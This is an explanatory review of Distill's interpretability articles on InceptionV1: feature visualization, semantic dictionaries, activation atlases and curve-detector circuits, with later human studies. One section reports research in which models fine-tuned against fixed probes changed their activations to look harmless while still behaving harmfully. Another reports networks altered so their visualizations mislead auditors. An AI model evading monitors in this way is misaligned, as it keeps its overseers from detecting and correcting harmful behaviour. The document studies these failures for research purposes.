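# Distill's Interpretability Articles and Their Influence, from Feature Visualization to Transformer Circuits

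## How Feature Visualization (2017) showed what a neuron detects

Distill was an online machine-learning research journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. A series of its articles investigated what an image classifier computes between the input pixels and the output label. The series began with feature visualization, which generates pictures showing what a single neuron responds to. Later articles covered whole layers, and then the weights that connect neurons.

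Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, were the founding editors of *Distill*. The launch announcement, Nielsen (2017), described articles in which readers could change a model and immediately see the effect, which a PDF does not allow. The editors were volunteers, and they spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, according to Distill (2021), the notice suspending the journal. They also wrote for it. Olah was the first author of *Feature Visualization* (2017), with Mordvintsev and Schubert, and Ian Goodfellow, who was not an author, stepped in to run the review.

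### The network and its forerunner pictures

Nearly all of this work concerns one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and described it that year in *Going deeper with convolutions*.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer holds many small filters, each a grid of weights. The layer slides each filter over its input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds the products. Negative totals become zero. The result is an activation, which measures how strongly the filter responds at that position. A filter's activations at all positions make up a channel. Strictly, a neuron is a channel at one position, though the Distill articles often use the word for the whole channel. The layer mixed4e has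 832 channels on a 14 by 14 grid of positions, or 163,072 activations per image. Each layer feeds the next, so later layers can respond to combinations of patterns that earlier layers detected. The last of the 22 layers gives one score per class.

A person can inspect all of these weights, but outside the first layer, they can't tell from a table of a few thousand numbers whether a channel responds to fur or to wheels.

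Two years before the Distill article, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, had used such networks to generate images. They started from random noise and gradually adjusted the image towards what the network would classify as, for example, a banana. This worked badly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Pictures made for the class "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without one. They also amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to in ordinary photographs, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. This technique is called DeepDream. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the Distill article, presents the new work as building on it.

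### Optimizing an image

Training a network keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. For each pixel one can compute how much a chosen activation would rise if the pixel's value rose slightly. These numbers together are the gradient, and the method moves the image a small step along it, over and over:

x ← x + η ∇ₓ f(x)

Here x is the image, η the step size and f the objective, the quantity to maximize. Erhan and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2009. Olah and colleagues set out several choices of f:

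| Objective | Quantity to maximize | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layerₙ[x, y, z] | one channel at one position |
| Channel | layerₙ[:, :, z] | one channel at all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | layerₙ[:, :, :]² | squared activations of a whole layer |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] | raw score for class k |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | score for class k relative to all other classes |

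Most pictures in the article use the channel objective. The DeepDream objective produces the bird in the cloud because it squares the activations. The gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation, so optimization favors whatever is already strong. For classes, optimizing the raw score gave better pictures than optimizing the probability. The usual explanation is that an optimizer can raise a probability by suppressing the other classes, without adding anything that looks like the target class. Feature Visualization also suggests that the probability may be harder to optimize.

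*Feature Visualization* argues for optimizing an image instead of searching the dataset for photographs that activate the channel, because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate" with them. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show the rest of the dog's face, so a set of them doesn't show which of the two the channel needs. An optimized image should contain only what raises the activation. This is the main claim for the method, and later experimenters tested it directly.

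### Keeping out the noise

The method fails if it is run exactly as described, because the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that still raise the activation. Olah and colleagues consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier go wrong. They do not fully understand the cause, but they trace much of it to strided convolutions and pooling, the operations that shrink the grid by skipping positions or merging neighbours. A gradient passing back through such an operation affects some pixels more strongly than the ones beside them, in a checkerboard pattern, and each optimization step adds more of this pattern to the image.

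Every remedy restricts the image somehow. Without any restriction the result is noise, while the heaviest restriction amounts to searching a dataset, which brings back misleading correlations. The article sorts the options in between into three families.

Frequency penalties target high-frequency noise directly, either by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. They also remove real detail, because edges contain high frequencies too, although a filter that preserves edges helps a little.

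With random transformations, the program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so it reinforces only patterns that still activate the neuron after the change. Even small transformations are very effective.

A learned prior is a second model, trained on real images, that confines the search to realistic pictures. Learned priors produce the most photorealistic results, but nobody can be sure which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the prior.

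Feature Visualization's main technical contribution is a change of coordinates. The optimizer adjusts Fourier coefficients, the amounts of coarse and fine waves that add up to the image, instead of pixel values. Natural images hold much more energy in coarse waves than in fine ones, and the method rescales the frequencies so that all have equal energy. A step of a given size then changes the broad structure much more than the fine grain. Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. Feature Visualization measures this correlation in the training set and uses a standard matrix factorization (the Cholesky decomposition) to turn the three colours into uncorrelated coordinates.

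Mathematicians call such a change preconditioning. It doesn't change which images are the best possible, but it changes which of them the search finds and how fast. "Feature Visualization" could not settle whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a restriction. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests it was only slow. On the other hand, the new coordinates reduced noise even without any other remedy.

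The full recipe combines the new coordinates with the transformations. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate, runs for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program

- pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges
- shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels
- rescales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05
- rotates it by up to 5 degrees either way
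- shifts it again, by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding.

A checkerboard raises the activation only while it lines up with the network's grid, and shifting the image disrupts that alignment. Scaling and rotating the image disrupt patterns that depend on an exact size or angle. A dog's snout still raises the activation after all three changes. The method uses no learned prior, so nothing in the picture can come from a second model.

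### Dog fur, and a neuron for cats and cars

A clean picture can still mislead, because it shows only one input out of the many that might activate the channel. The authors therefore generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j is active in the same places:

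G(i, j) = Σ over x, y of layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j]

The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of images a and b:

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Summing over positions discards where textures appear but records which ones occur together, so moving the same dog's head to another corner of the image does not increase the diversity score.

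The diversity term helped show that unit 143 of layer mixed4a detects fur. The simple visualization has two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, the images all show fur, but some have no eyes and in one the edges curve upwards. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the channel detects fur, and they included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate it. However, the term can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and it does not separate variants cleanly. For a channel that detects balls, it produced images that blend several kinds of ball.

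Other channels did not fit any single description. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. The Circuits articles later called this a polysemantic neuron and treated it as a serious obstacle. Feature Visualization concluded, more mildly, that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

Feature Visualization also considered directions as an alternative to single neurons. If a layer's activations are treated as coordinates, with one axis per neuron, then any weighted combination of neurons is a direction in this space, and the optimizer can maximize it just like a single neuron. Adding a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. Earlier studies disagreed on whether single neurons are special. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions were just as meaningful, while Bau, Zhou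 and colleagues found in 2017 that single neurons were interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues mostly agreed with the second finding, reporting that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They gave no counts and hand-picked the random directions in their figure, so this is an impression from experience, not a measurement. They wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to choose good directions.

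### Testing the pictures on people

If a visualization shows what a channel detects, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new photographs will activate the channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied reference images for a channel and then picked which of two photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy with a single reference image was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs, and experts did no better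 than lay people.

The optimized images are informative, but photographs are more so. This does not quite refute the 2017 claim, because the test images were photographs from the same collection as the natural references, and participants could match them on background and other incidental features. Photographs may be more informative because they include the correlates that optimization removes.

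Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) closed this gap in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activates a channel, one with a patch covering the area that mattered most to the channel and one with a patch covering the area that mattered least. They then asked 323 people, recruited online, which version still activated the channel more. Doing well should require knowing what causes the activation, not just what correlates with it. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images, about 67% with optimized images, and 66 to 67% with photographs or a mixture of the two. If optimized images do isolate causes better than photographs, participants did not seem able to use that advantage.

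Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found the same pattern beyond InceptionV1 in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, and photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network on which they compared the two. They left two vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, out of that comparison because researchers had no generally accepted way to generate visualizations for them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two of the nine networks, they also made the task slightly harder by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the extreme. With synthetic references, performance on this harder task fell close to chance. This is probably the most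 damaging result for feature visualization, since a channel is rarely activated to its extreme.

The absolute scores in these experiments may be unreliable. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with moderately activating photographs, which carry almost no information about the channel. Participants should have dropped to 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently by using the weakly activating references to work out what the channel did not respond to. The two networks swap places in the ranking when their original scores are measured against these baselines. The comparison between photographs and synthetic images looks safer, because participants could use elimination in both conditions.

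In their own replacement task, participants see a synthetic visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps together, then click where they think the feature will appear in a new photograph or describe it in words. There is no second image, so they can't answer by elimination. This is close to how *Feature Visualization* studied the dog-fur channel, but because participants see all the material together, the task doesn't show what the synthetic image adds.

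### When a visualization misleads

The experiments above measure how much people learn from the pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the pictures reflect the network's ordinary behaviour. They showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualizations show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs barely changes. An auditor therefore cannot rely on visualizations of a network that somebody else trained.

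This need not worry a researcher whose network hasn't been modified, but their second finding might. They compared the activations that a class visualization produces in unmodified InceptionV1 with those that photographs of the same class produce. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for crocodile photographs were about as similar to those for the crocodile visualization as to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. The optimized image therefore seems to reach the right output by a different route through the network than photographs do. The test covered only visualizations of the final layer, so it does not directly show that visualizations of middle-layer channels, such as the dog-fur one, have the same fault.

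In ResNet-50, 156 channels (0.69%) never activate on any ImageNet training image but still yield normal-looking visualizations. InceptionV1 has no such channels.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what feature visualization can show. Suppose a person knows which images maximize and minimize a function, and the function's values there, and uses this information to predict its values on other images. For any prediction rule, some function fits the same information but makes the rule wrong on at least one image by at least half the function's range. Always guessing the midpoint is never off by more than half the range, so the images don't improve the worst-case guarantee. The theorem covers neural networks in general, but people in the experiments did beat chance, so trained networks are evidently easier to predict than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues deny that the method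 is a "dead end".

More recent work has concentrated on making better pictures, because the 2017 method often works poorly on other networks. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used the Fourier method to generate images for ImageNet classes, then tested whether the network used to generate them could classify them. ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3% to the intended class. Instead of maximizing an activation, VITAL adjusts the image until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are for real reference photographs. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of these images correctly, and the 58 people in the study found them much easier to name. However, this approach is closer to the dataset end of the 2017 spectrum, where pictures are more realistic but correlations reappear. To limit these for inner neurons, VITAL weights activations by their relevance to the neuron under study.

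Some networks are also harder to interpret than others. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study of 174 people that compared the 2017 method, a newer one called MACO, and no visualization. Participants found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than two convolutional networks.

"By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding," Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017. They described it as one building block to combine with other tools. The problems they left open included how neurons interact and which units are most meaningful to look at.

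## How Building Blocks (2018) and Activation Atlas (2019) widened the view from neurons to layers

A picture of what a channel detects does not show how the rest of the network uses the channel's output. The dog-fur channel might be strongly active on a photograph of a spaniel and still contribute almost nothing to the answer "spaniel". Starting from a single photograph is also limiting, because it activates only a small part of what a layer can represent. Two further Distill articles addressed these problems using InceptionV1. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) followed single photographs through the network. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped whole layers.

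### The cube of activations

For one photograph, a layer's activations form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. A column of the block holds the values of every channel at one position, so the layer mixed4e has 196 columns of 832 numbers each.

*Building Blocks* makes the numbers readable by pairing each activation with a feature visualization of its neuron and sorting the pairs by strength. It calls the result a semantic dictionary. Many of the pictures resemble familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. *Building Blocks* favors pictures over verbal labels because labels lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to.

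A semantic dictionary is limited by the quality of its pictures, and it assumes that a neuron means roughly the same thing in every photograph. *Building Blocks* acknowledges that some neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, break this assumption, but argues that a detector can be useful to think about even if it is flawed.

The optimizer can also generate one image for a whole column by treating its 832 numbers as a direction. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of small images that matches the layout of the photograph.

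### Attribution from activations and gradients

Attribution estimates how much each activation contributed to an output. *Building Blocks* uses a linear approximation, which multiplies the activation by the gradient of the class score, meaning the rate at which the score would rise if the activation rose. For a whole column h, this becomes a dot product:

attribution of h to class c = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

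Here is an example with invented numbers, for the class "Labrador retriever":

| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Grass | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Pointed ear | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The grass channel is the most active, but the floppy-ear channel contributes most to the score. A semantic dictionary alone would list grass first.

The most common way to show attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels of the input photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a single pixel has little to do with a concept like "Labrador", and that changing the brightness alters every pixel but not what the photograph shows. They instead applied attribution to hidden layers, so a user can check whether a floppy ear at some position mattered to the classification.

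The same calculation works between two hidden layers, with a later channel's activation in place of the class score. A user who clicks on the floppy-ear channel sees the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it supports most. The user can thus trace "Labrador retriever" back through the layers.

### Grouping neurons

This produces far too much information, because hundreds of channels contribute slightly to any answer and mixed4e alone has more than 160,000 neurons. Summing each channel over all positions shortens the list but loses the locations, and the floppy-ear result is much more interesting when readers also know that the detector responded at the dog's ears.

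*Building Blocks* therefore looks for groups of neurons that are active together. It flattens the cube into a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ W H, with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H is a mixture of channels, and the matching column of W records how strongly that mixture is present at each position. A group could therefore combine several ear detectors with the positions of the ears. With six groups, the 163,072 activations of mixed4e reduce to 6,168 numbers. The technique, non-negative matrix factorization, lets groups add but never cancel, so it describes the activations less efficiently than an unrestricted factorization would. However, Building Blocks reports that, in practice, the groups were more independent and more meaningful. The user can also factorize the attributions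 instead of the activations, to emphasize what caused the answer over what the network detected.

Each set of groups applies to only one photograph, which is good enough for image editing. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method to an image generator. A sparse autoencoder first splits the generator's activations into 10,240 learned features. The factorization then groups the features active in one image into a few paintable concepts, usually three to eight. One group draws a cat's head. Its strongest feature alone draws a creature that isn't recognizably a cat, so the group captures something that single features miss.

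### How far to trust attribution

The linear approximation can fail because networks are not linear. Suppose, in the invented example, that the floppy-ear channel affects the score only through a later neuron, which passes on half of the amount above 2. At an activation of 4, the gradient is still 0.5 and the attribution is still 2.0, but deleting the channel would lower the score by only 1.0.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged that many attribution methods looked unreliable and that attribution itself might be a flawed idea. They thought attribution between adjacent layers was well justified because the mapping there is close to linear. For layers further apart, their only evidence was their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output was more consistent than attribution to the input.

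Tests of pixel attribution support the low opinion of it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarizes two of them. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps can be insensitive to the network's parameters. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest attribution, retrained the network, and found several methods little better than a random ranking. Later researchers showed that tests that remove pixels can be distorted by how the pixels are removed.

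The best evidence on hidden layers comes from language models, where researchers can check the estimate by intervening. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient. If the replacement value is zero, this product is the *Building Blocks* formula with the sign reversed.

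Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimated and measured effects on 100 pairs of prompts that differ in who gives an object to whom. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, the two had almost no correlation (0.006). Replacing the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method, raised the correlation to 0.956.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to its source. For a change δ in an activation, the true effect on the output M is

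∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H contains the second derivatives of M. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Most of the error comes from the second, which depends on nonlinearities in the later layers and not on the component itself, as with the threshold neuron in the invented example. Correcting for the component's own curvature made matters worse, with errors above 750%. Computing the second term through the whole network helped, and a version that takes several small steps cut the error by up to 82% in a model with 8 billion parameters.

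These results fit the 2018 argument about adjacent layers, which have little of the network between them. They give less reason to trust attribution from a middle layer to the output, though none of these studies tested InceptionV1.

### Training against the display

*Building Blocks* also proposed using interpretability to train networks. A person who could inspect how a model reaches a decision could correct it when it gave right answers for the wrong reasons. The paper added a parenthetical warning that such training optimizes the model to look good in the interface, and that "this may lead to the model fooling us".

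By 2026 researchers disagreed about using interpretability techniques in training, which critics called "the most forbidden technique". In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), Satya Benson restated the worry that optimizing against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, though he was unsure whether this applied to Goodfire's method. Neel Nanda replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that he did not know whether the practice would be good for frontier models, but thought it was a clear mistake not to find out.

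Experiments partly support the warning. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Libon and colleagues fine-tuned language models against probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. With fixed probes, the activations changed so that the probes classified them as harmless, but the harmful behavior continued. When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, harmfulness fell substantially, and a newly trained probe could still detect it about as well as before. The resulting models rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model interpreted the request as being for a "bomb dish", meaning a tasty one, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

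In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came closer to the 2018 proposal by training against attribution. Their penalty is the average squared attribution of an unwanted concept, so a model may represent the concept but is penalized for using it. In an image dataset where the background perfectly predicted the type of bird, the penalty removed the dependence on the background. In some other experiments, they penalized a probe's score directly, which badly degraded the original probe. Refitted probes recovered the concept in most settings, but in some cases it survived only in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

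So the warning holds for a detector that stays fixed while the model changes, and refitting the detector has mostly been enough so far. Neither group trained against feature visualizations, which people can't refit as they can a probe. Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that its feature visualizations displayed the Mona Lisa, which shows how little such pictures can reflect a network's behavior when someone deliberately manipulates them.

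### A map of one layer

Semantic dictionaries and attribution describe one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues wanted to see a whole layer at once. They argued that visualizing each neuron separately was not enough because the network uses neurons in combination. They compared individual neurons to the letters of an alphabet, which show less of a language than its common words do.

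Activation Atlas ran a million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. This gave a million vectors of several hundred numbers each. It arranged them on a plane using UMAP, an algorithm that lays out high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar points together. It then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors within each cell, and generated an image for each average. It also averaged the attributions in each cell and labelled the cell with the class that its average activation most supported.

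The usual objective for a direction v is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces. The atlas uses

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The plain dot product rewards any strong activation that partly overlaps with v. Take a v of length 1, and invent two images for it. One produces an activation of length 10 at 60 degrees to v and scores 5, while the other produces a perfectly aligned activation of length 4 and scores 4. With n = 2 the scores become 1.25 and 4, and the aligned image wins. This matters for an atlas because neighboring cells differ mainly in the proportions in which neurons are active, and those proportions set the angle. The authors reported simply that emphasizing angle helped.

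In the atlas of mixed4c, a middle layer, animal heads shade into fur, then into legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Comparing layers shows concepts merging and splitting. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but a single activation in mixed5b combines them. Activation Atlas bases these observations on browsing and does not measure them.

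### Baseballs and sharks

Activation Atlas tested one kind of prediction. An atlas can show only the activations that support a given class, or plot two classes together, with the difference in attribution along the horizontal axis. In the plot of "snorkel" against "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. The plot of "grey whale" against "great white shark" had a detector that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

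Activation Atlas tested whether a baseball would make a whale look more like a shark to the classifier. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles beside a frying pan was less effective at changing the classification to "wok", which fits the plot, where noodles lay nearer the middle.

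The authors then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended label in about 2 in 5 images, or about half when the authors chose the best corner and size for each image. The authors also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't merely covering up evidence for the original class.

This is better evidence than the browsing, because the map suggested interventions that then worked. But the authors picked the patches by hand, tested a single network, and noted that many comparisons reveal no such patch. They also conceded that adversarial patches, which are optimized to fool the classifier, are far more effective.

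They expected a more systematic search to find natural patches better than browsing does, and it did. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) reports an automated method that reproduced every known attack of this kind on ImageNet classifiers. Of the 50,000 natural images it tried as patches, 6.9% worked at least half the time, but only one in 1,000 did so between unrelated classes.

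### Limits of the map, and its successors

An atlas shows only activations that occur in its sample, although 100,000 images were often enough. It also doesn't show how activations combine. Neurons can combine in far more ways than any sample contains, and readers can't use a flat map to work out what a new combination would mean.

The atlas depends heavily on the projection settings and grid size. The projection affects both the layout and which activations the program averages together. Vectors that are far apart in the network's activation space can land in one cell, and the picture then shows a blend that may match none of them. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the original vectors instead, but found the pictures subjectively worse.

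*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) measured how stable UMAP is by projecting 31 datasets repeatedly, up to 1,000 times each, with the default settings. On some datasets the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a featureless cloud of random points the layout barely changed, but it consistently showed dense and sparse areas that were not in the data. Rerunning an atlas is therefore a weak check, and adding a little noise to the data first is a better one. The class atlases use t-SNE instead, which has its own problem, stated in the title of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025).

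In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues tested whether experts can read an atlas. They built atlases for a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue, and four pathologists independently labelled the pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.58 for nine types of colorectal tissue. For broad cancer groups it was 0.82 in a set of five cancers but 0.37 in a set of eleven, and for the eleven individual cancers it was 0.11. The pathologists also agreed less on real images of the harder categories, so the atlases were not the only cause of the disagreement. Agreement shows that experts read a picture the same way, but not that the network uses what they read.

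Most of the recent maps in this style plot a network's components instead of its activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) places each component in the space of a model that relates images to text, so users can search for components by typing a word. *X-SYS* (2026) describes its UMAP display, where a search for "watermark" can turn up components that respond to an irrelevant mark on the training images. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) maps features from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 and highlights those active on a given news article. Because the features keep the same positions, a reader can compare two articles on one map.

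Comparing two networks is harder because, as Carter and colleagues admitted, atlases of even slightly different models have no common layout. This made atlases of little use to researchers trying to improve a model. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, 2025) compares concepts across four vision transformers by matching them directly, without a map, and finds that more supervision in training tends to make their representations less semantically organized.

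## What the Circuits thread (2020–2021) found in a network's weights

An activation shows that a neuron responded to a photograph, but not how the network's weights produced that response. Olah began trying to interpret the weights in 2018, and by 2020 he was doing so with a team at OpenAI.

Each weight links two neurons, and it means little until a researcher knows what both detect. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared the network to a computer program. Neurons are the variables, feature visualizations give them memorable names, and the weights are the code that computes each variable from earlier ones. For example, one neuron in the layer mixed3a responds to the absence of colour. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors in the layer before, so it roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …).

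Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed three claims about neural networks:

1. **Features** are the basic units of a network. A feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron.
2. **Circuits** are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. Researchers can study and understand both features and circuits rigorously.
3. **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

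"Zoom In" called its claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, an experimental format in which Distill collected short articles on one narrow subject, with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel, which had more than 600 members by January 2021. The thread grew to nine articles, mostly about InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons if each channel counts as one. That is few enough for a group to examine one by one. One article sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, some of which it describes as just convenient categories. In his talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of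 the 10,000 neurons quite well.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team most closely studied ten neurons in the layer mixed3b, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Researchers broadly agreed that networks contain edge detectors but disagreed about detectors for ears or faces, and curve detectors fell between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels.

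Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves:

1. Optimizing an image to activate one of them reliably produces a curve.
2. The photographs that activate it most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. It responds to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. As a photograph rotates, the neuron's response fades and the next neuron in the family takes over.
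5. The weights leading into the neuron describe a method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that rely on it detect shapes containing curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights that the team wrote by hand, following the same method, produce similar responses.

It is easier to show that neuron 3b:379 detects curves when it fires strongly than when it fires weakly. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly, and activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. It could respond to curves when it fires strongly and to something else the rest of the time.

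To check this, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The groups separated fairly cleanly by activation, but he had seen no curve in many of the images that activated the neuron. Attribution to the previous layer showed that many of these contained faint curves. He had also started to see afterimages from looking at so many curves, which made the faint ones hard to judge.

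The team then weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs:

contribution of level a = a × p(a)

Expected activation weights the strength of an activation by how often it occurs, so one that is ten times as strong but ten times as rare counts the same. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. They may be right, but 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the figure is based on one person's labels for one neuron.

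Drawn curves gave a clearer result, exciting the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, which makes some sense, since a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius.

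The same test showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and found the problem as early as the network's second layer. A description such as "detects curves in this orientation" therefore summarises the neuron's behaviour well but is too imprecise to predict its exact response reliably.

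The team planned to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it. They argued that a few seconds with a feature visualization and some photographs are usually enough to identify a neuron family's main function, and that they spent the months confirming and refining their understanding of it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported curve detectors beyond the original ten neurons that can't be found by examining one neuron at a time.

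### How the network builds a curve detector

The detectors in mixed3b draw mainly on line detectors and on cruder curve detectors. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. Before negative totals become zero, the later neuron's value at position (x, y) is

z(x, y) = b + Σᵢ Σ_{u,v} wᵢ[u, v] · aᵢ(x+u, y+v)

where aᵢ is the activation of earlier neuron i, wᵢ is its grid of weights and b is a constant. This simplifies the real network slightly. InceptionV1 has a small intermediate step here, and the team multiplied its weights into the grid, ignoring one point at which negative values become zero.

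When the earlier and later detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or zero. The later neuron therefore responds most strongly when there is a short piece of curve at every point along a longer one. In an invented example, five weights tracing an arch are 2 and the other twenty are −1. If the earlier detector activates at 1 in each of the five positions on the arch, it adds 10 to the later neuron's total. Five such activations elsewhere in the grid would subtract 5.

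Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so they inhibit the later neuron. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation. The thread calls this equivariance, and it means that a researcher who understands one member of the family mostly understands the others.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their understanding of a curve-detecting circuit by building a replica of it. According to Olah, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The replica's neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the trained network's did.

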